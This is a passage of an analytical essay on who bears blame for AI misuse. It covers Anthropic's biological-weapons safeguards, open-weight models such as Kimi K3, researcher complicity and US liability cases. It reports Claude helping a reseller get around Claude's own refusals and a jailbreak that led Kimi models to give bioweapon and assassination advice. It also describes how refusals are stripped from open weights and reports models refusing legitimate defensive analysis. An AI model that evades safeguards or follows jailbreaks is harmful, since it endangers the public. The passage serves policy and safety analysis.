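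CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mistakenly reports that Anthropic said the five cases "provide evidence of capability" but cannot show real-world use. Anthropic had written this about controlled tests, and offered the cases because tests have that weakness.

Outsiders can't check the cases, since Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents to protect the scientists. The company also has an interest in its main conclusion, that vetted accounts like its own are the only safe way to provide advanced biological abilities. The radio station WDBO noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. But Anthropic also described Claude helping a reseller get around Claude's refusals, which a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out.

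Nobody is known to have been harmed in these cases, so there is no damage to assign responsibility for. If there were, the reseller would have the weakest excuse. It sold access to a general tool, as the hosting company Corran did in the waterworks story, but it also knew which requests the safeguards blocked and built a way around those safeguards.

### Knowledge and disclosure

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If such a group carried out an attack with the model's help, the victims' lawyers would start with that sentence to show that Anthropic knew of the risk. The moral argument is that people are more to blame for a risk they knew about, just as a driver who sets off knowing that the brakes are failing is more to blame than one who never thought about them.

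But knowledge of a danger does not make an act wrong. A surgeon may know that an operation kills one patient in fifty and still be right to perform it. Knowledge makes things worse only if the decision was already unjustified, because it removes the excuse of ignorance. So the sentence about Mythos 5 proves that Anthropic foresaw a kind of harm, but does not settle whether releasing the model was reasonable. The comparison with surgery is also too favorable to the laboratory in one respect, because the patient agrees to the operation and benefits from it, while the people who would catch an engineered disease have not agreed to the risk.

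Treating the published sentence as an aggravating fact would also reward a rival that ran no tests or kept the results to itself. As in the waterworks story, judging both companies by what competent testing would have revealed solves only part of this problem. Lawmakers could do more by requiring all laboratories to test and publish, or by limiting how plaintiffs may use a voluntary report. American courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when it is offered to prove negligence, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make them.

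Disclosure deserves some credit because it lets governments and other developers prepare, but it is not a substitute for precautions. Unlike a warning on a bottle, which protects the person who might drink from it, a system card gives almost no protection to a person who might one day be infected.

### Safeguards

A laboratory's most direct defence is that it knew of the danger and acted on it. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses real-time filters, checks on who may bypass them, rewards for finding weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. It describes the remaining risk of a catastrophe from known weapons as low but not negligible.

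This defence is fairly good where novices are concerned. A novice needs help with many steps over a long time, which gives the filters many chances to catch them, and is unlikely to run a network of false accounts. The bird flu case supports this, since even an experienced researcher had to make do with weak models. Anthropic also accepted a real drawback, which is that the filters react to a wide range of biological questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls that range "sometimes comically" broad.

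It is a poor defence against a capable state. Anthropic thought such a state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not believe states were prioritising this, but it said its protections were still under development, and a critic can fairly ask why it did not finish them first.

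Anthropic could reply that a thief can also steal the weights of an unreleased model, so withholding Fable 5 from the public would have done little to reduce this danger. That seems right, but it places the responsibility on the earlier decision to train the model. A laboratory that can't yet protect a model from the people it most fears has a reason not to train it, however well it filters the public's questions.

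The poxvirus and toxin cases show a different limit of the filters. The filters allow that work by design, because Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons, and because someone developing a painkiller can make the same request. More accurate filters would not solve this, because distinguishing that person from someone developing a weapon requires information about who they are, which the request does not contain.

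### Benefits to medicine and defence

The benefits are real. Botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon, now treats migraine. The rice exercise was about defending a staple crop and seems to have compressed months of work into two days.

Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether benefits like these justify the risk. Suppose a model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people. That is ten expected deaths a year, and even slightly faster medical research would outweigh them. If the model adds one in a thousand, it is ten thousand expected deaths a year, and the benefit from research would have to be much larger. Neither the Hong trial nor Anthropic's exercises can distinguish between these two cases. The company that wants to release the model also makes the estimate, and most of the people at risk have no say in it.

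The best reply to the appeal to benefits is that a laboratory can deliver most of them without giving everyone access. It can offer the model's biological abilities to vetted researchers, as Anthropic does, and keep the filters on for everybody else. Vetting will exclude some legitimate users, such as an unknown student with a good idea or a respectable laboratory in a country that the company doesn't serve. Most of the 35 projects in Anthropic's search were harmless, so regional blocks must also have denied access to some harmless scientists. These people have grounds for complaint, but most medical progress probably doesn't depend on them. The benefits are therefore a reason to train such a model and restrict access to it, if the laboratory can prevent theft, but a much weaker reason to release it without restrictions.

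### "Someone else would build it"

The replacement argument holds that a laboratory is not to blame for training a dangerous model, because a rival would soon train an equally dangerous one and the laboratory's restraint would save nobody. The chikungunya case supports the factual part of this argument, since the reseller's software turned to a competitor when Claude refused. Open-weight models of similar ability would make any one company's refusals even more futile.

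The argument that a rival would have reached the same ability anyway is weaker if the rival would have got there later. If it would have taken a year longer, the laboratory is responsible for the loss of a year in which governments and hospitals could have prepared. This matters most for the leading laboratory. Expert testers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, so there may have been no equivalent model in June 2026.

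A rival's model may also depend on the laboratory's work. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission since February 2026. Its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied conversations contain little about either subject, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has commercial reasons to complain about copying, but if its claims are right, a laboratory that says others would have built the model anyway is partly describing an effect of its own work. Anthropic appears to recognize this problem, since it added filters to Fable 5 to avoid helping other developers build systems with similar risks.

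The rival might instead be independent and only a week behind. The American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz considers a case with this structure in *Complicity* (2000). So many aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945 that hardly any single crew affected the outcome. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, almost no airman would have been accountable for the city's destruction. Kutz concludes that each was accountable because he intentionally did his part in what they did together.

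His principle does not fully apply to rival companies, because they compete and have no joint plan. But it shows why people can be to blame even when their actions made no difference. A dealer in stolen cars, for example, is still to blame if another dealer would have sold them instead.

The replacement argument is more useful for choosing a remedy than for excusing a company. If one laboratory's withdrawal would achieve nothing, the remedy is an agreement or law that binds all laboratories. A company that uses the argument to excuse itself ought to be working for one.

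### Careful people in the lead

A laboratory can argue that it makes things better, because if dangerous models are coming anyway, it is best that cautious people build them first. This is a more ambitious claim than saying that the laboratory makes no difference.

Anthropic's record in 2026 gives this some support, since a careless leader would probably have done less. Anthropic published the doubtful judgement about the CB-2 threshold and restricted Fable 5 even though it had found the model below that threshold. It also told governments and other laboratories about the chikungunya work, which they might not otherwise have discovered. As far as Anthropic knows, no other firm had published evidence that people might be misusing its own products to develop biological weapons.

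The drawback of this claim is that a company can lead only by continuing to advance the frontier, and each new model gives competitors a target and something to copy. Precautions also have to fit the launch schedule. Anthropic says that it favoured broad filters over precise ones "in order to launch Fable more quickly". That choice inconvenienced honest biologists but endangered nobody, whereas going ahead before the protections against theft by states were ready could endanger people.

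One company's departure wouldn't leave a world without frontier laboratories, though critics sometimes argue as if it would. A defender can fairly point this out, but can't rely on the company's own word that it is careful, because every laboratory can say that its rivals are worse. The company's claim to be more careful than its rivals would be more credible if it had at some point given up its lead because a model turned out to be too dangerous. Anthropic did not face that test under the biological thresholds with Mythos 5, because it judged the model to be just short of CB-2.

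### Researchers who take part

The individuals who train a company's models can ask whether some of the moral blame is theirs. This question is separate from any criminal liability of executives.

Kutz's principle fits better inside a company than between companies. A researcher who improves the training of a model like Mythos 5 intends her work to contribute to that model, as her colleagues do theirs. If training the model was wrong, she is accountable for that wrong, even if the model would have been finished on the same day without her. But she and her colleagues together built a product and imposed a risk; they did not attack anyone. So Kutz gives a reason to hold her accountable for the risk, and much less reason to hold her accountable for a terrorist's killings.

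In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acted, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A researcher at one of these laboratories does not share a terrorist's purpose, and her contribution is small and hard to trace. But the wrong could be among the worst imaginable, so even a small contribution can matter.

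She also knows a good deal about the risk, because her own company publishes its fears about the model. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive because nobody had told them otherwise. She does not have that excuse, but she may honestly believe that her company's fears are exaggerated or that the benefits are larger. That would lessen her blame if she had looked at the evidence with some care, though her salary gives her a reason to distrust her conclusion.

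An employee can say in her defence that she doesn't decide what the company releases and that somebody else would do her job if she left. The first argument is strong for most employees but weak for the few whose advice settles a release. The second depends on how rare her skills are. Laboratories are also somewhat inconsistent if they tell recruits that their talent is indispensable but tell critics that no individual makes a difference.

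### Working on safety from inside

People who test for danger and build safeguards have a better case for staying at a laboratory than people who add to a model's abilities. Without testers and safeguard builders, Anthropic would not have known how close Mythos 5 came to CB-2 and could not have filtered Fable 5. A careful tester also has a positive reason to stay, because the public is worse off if a careless one takes over. If someone equally good would replace a researcher who improves training, that shows only that leaving would be pointless.

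The objection is that safety work helps make releases possible. A company that could not filter biological questions might have had to withhold Fable 5. The person who built the filter made the release less dangerous but may also have caused it. On Kutz's view, that person is a full participant, because the aim of the work is a model that the company can sell.

Lepora and Goodin discuss a harsher version of this predicament. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid workers fed and treated refugees in camps run by the killers, who diverted aid to rebuild their strength. Some parts of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, and others stayed longer. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity can be the right choice overall if enough good depends on it, but that those who choose it must still answer for it.

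For a laboratory employee, this means that the defence of staying depends on facts she can check. One is whether test results ever change what the company does. At Anthropic they evidently did, because they led the company to restrict Fable 5. Other facts are harder to see from outside, such as whether managers have ever delayed a release they badly wanted and whether a tester can object without losing her influence. If an employee's reports are always accurate and published but never inconvenient for the company, she should suspect that she is mostly supplying reassurance.

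### Resigning

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. WDBO reported that he was leaving because he believed Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly, and that he shared fears that the technology could escape human control. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that he warned AI could threaten the existence of humanity. These concerns are broader than biological weapons, so his departure is not evidence about whether a model reached CB-1 or CB-2.

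Resigning ends a person's contribution to future models and lets them speak more freely. It also gives outsiders evidence, absent from company documents, that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up a job, though sincere people can be wrong about risk. Coxon's announcement came two days before Anthropic published its report on misuse, and reporters presented the two together.

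Resignation cannot take back work that is already in a model. On either theory of complicity, the person remains accountable for past work and has only stopped adding to it. The company also loses someone who might have objected to the next release. If the most worried people leave first, those who stay will be less worried on average, and the company may become more reckless. This is a serious consideration only for someone whose objections carry weight.

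It does not follow that researchers have a general duty to resign. A researcher who thinks the company's risks are justified may be mistaken, but she is acting on a judgement she would defend in public. The hardest position to defend is that of someone who thinks the risks are unjustified and whose daily work makes the models more capable. A safety researcher who also thinks the risks are unjustified can reasonably stay as long as her work changes decisions. She would do well to write down in advance what would make her leave, because each new model will seem like a reason to stay.

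## Open-weight models and the developers who release them

Anthropic can filter questions, vet customers and close accounts only because customers use its models on computers it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these safeguards for every copy that someone else runs. The main dispute about open-weight models is whether the developer is still responsible for what people do with those copies.

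### What release changes

A developer that releases a model's weights can later remove the files from its own site, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. Anthropic found the chikungunya project because a filter on its servers blocked a request. If the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen the request.

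Other people can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and that training changed the same numbers that store its knowledge of chemistry or programming. Anyone who can change those numbers can weaken the refusals and keep most of the knowledge, for far less than it cost to train the model. People then post the altered versions online, so later users don't need the skill to make them. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, lists more than 8,000 under one common label for such versions, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of these are probably small or outdated, so the number is better evidence that removal is easy than that it is dangerous.

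None of this applies to the copy a developer runs itself. Companies that publish weights often also offer the model through their own website or app, where they can filter and monitor it as a company with a closed model would.

### The gap between open and closed models

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but the gap is narrowing. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On its tests of hacking ability, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned that defenders have only a "short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

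Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also quotes the institute as finding a wider gap outside its narrow cyber tasks. He links this to a common industry view that open models can look strong on tests but cope less well with unfamiliar problems. So the gap may be longer than four to seven months for the hardest work. The estimate also covers only hacking, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

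Because open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, a closed laboratory's report of a dangerous capability gives open-weight developers a rough idea of what their own models will be able to do a few releases later. Even a developer that has run no tests of its own can learn from the report what to test for, which limits what it can claim not to have foreseen.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

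Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a licence that lets other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot said K3 trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability before the weights were out and published the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. The other was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete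 attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

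K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. The evaluators had given K3 access to the network, and nobody was defending the machines. They concluded that under these conditions K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own.

K3's safeguards did not block any of this. The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to make the comparison, but those safeguards stay on in the public versions. So a criminal might get more help from K3 than from an American model that is much better at hacking.

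On 12 September Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, reported that its researchers had jailbroken two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July, using prompts to bypass their safety rules. The models then gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was more worried that a jailbroken Kimi also suggested other harmful projects without being asked. The firm also believed that attackers could use K2.6 to run code on the computers hosting it and reach the internet from there.

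Ghosh points out in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice on weapons would work. This gap is important because chatbots often misled the novices in the Hong trial.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. It heard back only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting. Moonshot then said it welcomed outside scrutiny and was conducting an internal review, and told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" in its own tests. Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for publishing them, according to Ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, an Israeli report. Garraghan replied that Moonshot had known since July and that Mindgard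 had withheld the key details of the method.

The jailbreak is weaker evidence against open weights than the headlines suggested. Mindgard got its results by giving the models instructions, without altering any weights, and Garraghan himself calls jailbreaks common and relatively easy. Ynet describes the computers at risk as Moonshot's own, which suggests at least part of the problem was in a service Moonshot runs and can repair. Moonshot has the same duties for that service as a company that keeps its weights closed, and it apparently did not answer a specific warning for more than a month.

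Moonshot's answer is also irrelevant to the copies that other people run, because a high refusal rate measures a safeguard that they can remove. The risk after release depends on what the model can do once it no longer refuses, and a developer can measure this beforehand by testing a version without refusals.

### Who answers for a misused copy

Nobody is known to have been harmed with Kimi's help. But suppose a criminal steals a password for a small accountancy firm, uses a downloaded copy of K3 to take over the firm's network, and demands a ransom. The criminal is most to blame. Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting such people. That would help, although prosecution comes after the damage, and attackers in other countries often escape it.

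Moonshot can't say in this case that somebody else tampered with its safeguards, because K3 helps with such attacks without modification. Moonshot also had a warning from two government bodies while it still controlled the weights. In its favour, K3 got only six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, which was already available, and most companies have somebody or something defending their network. If the accountants sued, I would say that the harm was foreseeable and Moonshot knew of the risk, but that its lawyers could reasonably argue that the release changed little.

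If the criminal wanted a biological weapon, more people would probably be involved. Kimi refuses such requests by default, so someone would have to get past the refusals, most easily by downloading a version from which another person had removed them. That person may have meant no harm, since many people are tired of models that refuse harmless questions. Removing the refusals for private use adds little risk to others, but publishing the altered model gives it to people who couldn't have made it themselves. Whoever publishes it knows exactly which safeguard is missing, and so bears much of the blame. Moonshot's share of the blame is smaller than it would otherwise be, but the company could have foreseen the removal because thousands of altered models are publicly available.

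Hosting sites may store models for download or run them for customers. A library such as Hugging Face stores files and doesn't see what people do with them after downloading. It can still read the labels and take files down, which is easy but helps only a little because copies turn up elsewhere. Testing every upload would be disproportionate, but a library can reasonably act on specific reports and look closely at altered versions of the few most capable models. A company that runs models for its customers can do more, as Corran could in the waterworks story.

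The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials blocked the idea because they feared it would stifle innovation, according to Axios reporting summarised by PPC Land. Under the rule, victims could have sued a company that had money and was within reach of an American court, which may not be true of Moonshot. But no host can inspect a model's weights well enough to guarantee that they are secure, and the rule would not have covered criminals who run the model on their own computers.

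### The letter of July 2026

K3's release alarmed people in Washington as well as Silicon Valley. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed to have evidence that Moonshot had built K3 by improperly accessing American models. Officials raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that did this, and technology companies began to worry about wider restrictions on open weights.

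They answered with the letter mentioned in the first section, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy of 24 July has 25 signatories. The number soon reached 77 and had passed 270 by 3 August. The signatories concede that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

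Part of the developers' case for releasing model weights is economic. A hospital or a start-up can adapt an open model without training one from scratch, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on a single supplier. Competition between suppliers also lowers prices. These benefits are large and few people dispute them, but most of them don't require a model with dangerous capabilities. For example, a hospital can summarise patients' notes with a model that is unable to attack a computer network.

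The signatories' remaining arguments are about safety. They say that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one breach affects everybody. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for spam or fraud, where a regulator can respond after seeing the harm. It is a poor rule for an engineered disease, because the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

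Most of the parties to this argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, whether open or closed, and many other signatories make money by hosting or adapting open ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. But Google and OpenAI signed even though they also depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes. A company's revenue therefore doesn't reliably predict its position, or show whether that position is right.

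### GLM-5.2 and the investigation at Hugging Face

The signatories had a recent example of defensive use. Earlier that month, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the data from the attack, leading American models refused to help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. CNA reported that the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones".

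The episode shows that refusals can hurt defenders. An attacker has weeks to find a model that doesn't refuse, or to jailbreak one that does, while a company under attack has only hours. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that limits on legitimate defenders create an "asymmetric disadvantage" when attackers have capable models anyway. A developer that releases a model good at this sort of analysis can fairly claim credit for such uses, just as critics hold it responsible for harmful ones.

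But the example does not fully support Delangue's conclusion. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the data although it was far behind the American models at attacking, so the case does not show that defenders need open models with the most dangerous abilities. A closed company can also solve much of the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, but only after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, concluded from the case that companies should control access instead of refusing the same requests from everyone. Advance approval works best for well-known companies, and a small, unvetted firm may still need an open model during an attack.

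### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his reply to the letter on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some markets and give customers more control. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Against China, he preferred limiting chip sales and acting against large-scale distillation, whether or not the resulting models are open.

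He did not accept the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and his main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using common materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went as well as it did in the American vaccine programme of 2020.

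The two sides disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. A programmer can repair a software flaw within a day of its discovery, so sharing a tool that finds flaws may well favour defenders, at least where people install the repairs. Protecting a billion people against a disease takes much longer. The signatories rely on the experience of open-source software, which is good evidence about hacking but very little evidence about disease.

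Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities. He accepted that the tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China, and hoped that a shared fear of biological weapons would make this possible. The tests would be harder for open-weight models to pass. A closed model that passes with its filters in place may be safe enough to sell, but an open one has to pass without filters because users can remove them. The same standard would therefore block some open models whose closed equivalents could be sold. Anthropic mentions research on training models in separable parts, which might eventually narrow this difference.

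### Release as a choice

Those who hold the releasing developer responsible point out that it chooses to publish the weights, usually for its own reasons, and knows that it cannot undo the decision. It also knows that someone will remove the model's refusals, so their removal is a weak excuse, even though someone else commits the misuse.

Choi, whose comparison with charities appeared in the first section, argues that giving away code or a model does not cancel the usual reasons for requiring due care, even if it is generous and socially valuable. He asks only for negligence liability, under which a developer could be liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, regardless of whether its model was open or free.

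Jeremy Howard's earlier warning about a different proposal, that only companies with large legal teams could afford such liability, can also serve as a reply here. The concern is serious for a university group or a single programmer, but much less so for companies such as Zhipu, which raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July 2026 and uses open releases to win customers. A court can consider these differences when deciding how much care was reasonable.

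A second reply is that Choi's standard amounts to a ban, because a developer cannot exercise care after release. But most of the useful precautions come before release. A developer can test the model with its refusals removed, leave hazardous data out of training, give vetted researchers access first, or publish a smaller version. A developer who finds nothing alarming in the tests can publish the weights and still meet the standard. The standard does amount to a ban on a particular release if testing reveals a danger that no precaution can fix, which seems right.

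The third reply, that the attacker would have used another model, is harder to answer. Where several similar models are already free to download, a victim may be unable to show that any particular release made a difference, so even a careless developer could owe nothing. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much risk a release adds.

### Measuring the added risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to answer that question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should first name a specific threat, then establish how much risk it poses without open models and how well current defences handle it. The analyst should then present evidence that open models increase the risk, assess how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier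 studies, they found most of them incomplete. Some, for example, showed that a model could supply dangerous biological information but did not check whether the same information was available on the internet.

In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a risk that nobody had measured. He supposed that open models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compared this with a world in which only well-guarded closed models could. He guessed that the open models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by his count, and he put the added yearly chance of something similar at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. A chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching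 100,000 would take a chance about three times as high or some considerably worse pandemics.

He valued the loss at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were as large. Yet he thought such a release would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance of AI systems eventually taking control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and believed open models would reduce that risk by letting outside researchers study them and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He would not campaign for the releases, which he called "a large tax in blood", and he considered it aggressive for a company to make the decision alone.

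A commenter on the post questioned the benefit to safety research, writing that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. If that is right, developers could release small models, withhold large ones, and preserve most of the benefit. Greenblatt replied that he was uncertain, but expected researchers to use somewhat bigger models over time. He also conceded that the benefit would be much smaller if companies with closed models gave safety researchers better access.

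Greenblatt and Kapoor's group mainly disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a release adds risk, which guards against restrictions based on frightening demonstrations. Greenblatt makes a best guess and acts on it. This avoids waiting for proof, which might not come until a pandemic has occurred.

The evidence from 2026 gives both sides some support. The trial with 153 novices is the kind of comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, and its result makes Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths look too high for models of that generation. But the trial was too small to rule out a risk as low as the one he estimated, such as an extra chance of one in a thousand per year.

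The added risk from hacking is now measurable and greater than zero. K3 completed an attack that GLM-5.2 got only a third of the way through on average. But judging each release against the one before misses how these gains add up. K3 scored about eight points more than GLM-5.2 on the browser flaws, and the next open model may score eight points more than K3. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, even though together they give everybody an ability that nobody had two years earlier. A fairer baseline would include what defenders could have done with the extra time if the release had come later.

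Greenblatt named three abilities that would change his mind about releases: speeding up AI research by about half, surviving and spreading on computers without human help, and significantly speeding up the development of new biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert weapons teams, which comes close to the third. If open models trailed in biology by the same four to seven months as in hacking, which nobody has shown, one of them would reach that level between October 2026 and January 2027. On Greenblatt's view the argument for releasing it would then be much weaker, and Kapoor's group would have a specific threat to assess before the weights were public.

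### People who maintain the software

Anyone who downloads K3 also needs a program to run it. Some of these programs come from companies, including Ollama and LM Studio, which both signed the July letter. Volunteers do most of the work on others, such as llama.cpp, a widely used program that one programmer started in 2023 and hundreds more have since improved.

Moonshot and these volunteers played different roles, although critics of open weights sometimes group them together as the "open-source community". Moonshot chose what to train, could test the result, and decided whether to publish it. The volunteers wrote code that does arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives. If they withdrew it, a hospital's note-taking model would stop working along with the criminal's copy of K3, and the criminal could find a replacement more easily than the hospital.

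Maintainers sometimes know something about a particular model. A program may need new code before it can run a new model, so a maintainer sometimes works on support for that model, occasionally with its developer's help. This tells the maintainer how the model is built but usually not whether it can help make a weapon. If someone sent the maintainers credible evidence that it can, they could decline to add the code. But anyone else could write the code, so declining might cause a delay of only a few days, and it would be strange to blame the maintainers much for not causing it.

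Choi's standard applies to donated code as well as donated models. For volunteers who maintain a program, reasonable care means fixing its security holes and not shipping anything malicious. They have no model to test for dangerous abilities. Their position changes if the project starts doing another party's job. For example, a project that offers a catalogue of models for download has the duties of a hosting site for those models, and a maintainer who adds a button that removes refusals has made the same choice as someone who strips safeguards by hand.

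## Lawsuits over what users did with ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI says that it supplied a general tool, ChatGPT, and that somebody else misused it. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can make the same defence, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can refuse any request. American courts have accepted this defence from social networks, internet providers and the makers of video recorders. Plaintiffs from Florida, British Columbia and New York now argue that courts should reject it for chatbots, in suits over two mass shootings and a series of sexual images. No court has yet decided whether their factual claims are true.

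### The defence for general products

The modern defence began when film studios sued Sony because some buyers used its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to copy films. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court held in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) that the seller of such a device is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a television programme to watch later was one such use. The Court also noted that Sony's contact with its customers had ended at the sale.

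Grokster, which distributed a file-sharing program, lost a similar case in 2005. Its program had lawful uses too, but the Court found that the company had actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing the program to users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for pirated music.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to terrorism. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a company aids and abets such an attack only if it consciously and culpably takes part, and that these companies had treated the terrorists like any other users. But they said a supplier might be liable for selling a terrorist group something dangerous enough, citing a 1943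 case about a drug company that had mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice would need.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gunmakers whose weapons reach drug cartels through dishonest dealers. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, but not if they knowingly broke the law on gun sales. Mexico argued that they had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because Mexico had alleged at most that the companies knew some dealers broke the law and did little to stop them.

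In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox Communications, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. All nine justices voted to overturn the verdict. Seven held that a provider is liable for customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing about the infringement isn't enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but saw no good reason to rule out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for users' infringement.

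A supplier whose product has substantial lawful uses is fairly safe from liability, even if it knows that some customers misuse the product. It loses that protection if it encourages the misuse or designs the product for it. Outside copyright, it also loses protection if it knowingly assists a customer's wrongdoing, but this requires taking part in the wrongdoing, and knowing a good deal about the customer is not enough.

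In all five cases, however, the dispute was about when a company must answer for somebody else's wrong. A carmaker whose brakes fail can't defend itself by pointing out that most people drive lawfully, because the complaint is about the brakes. A plaintiff who wants to avoid the old decisions will therefore focus on what the company itself did badly rather than on how it helped the criminal.

### Florida's complaint

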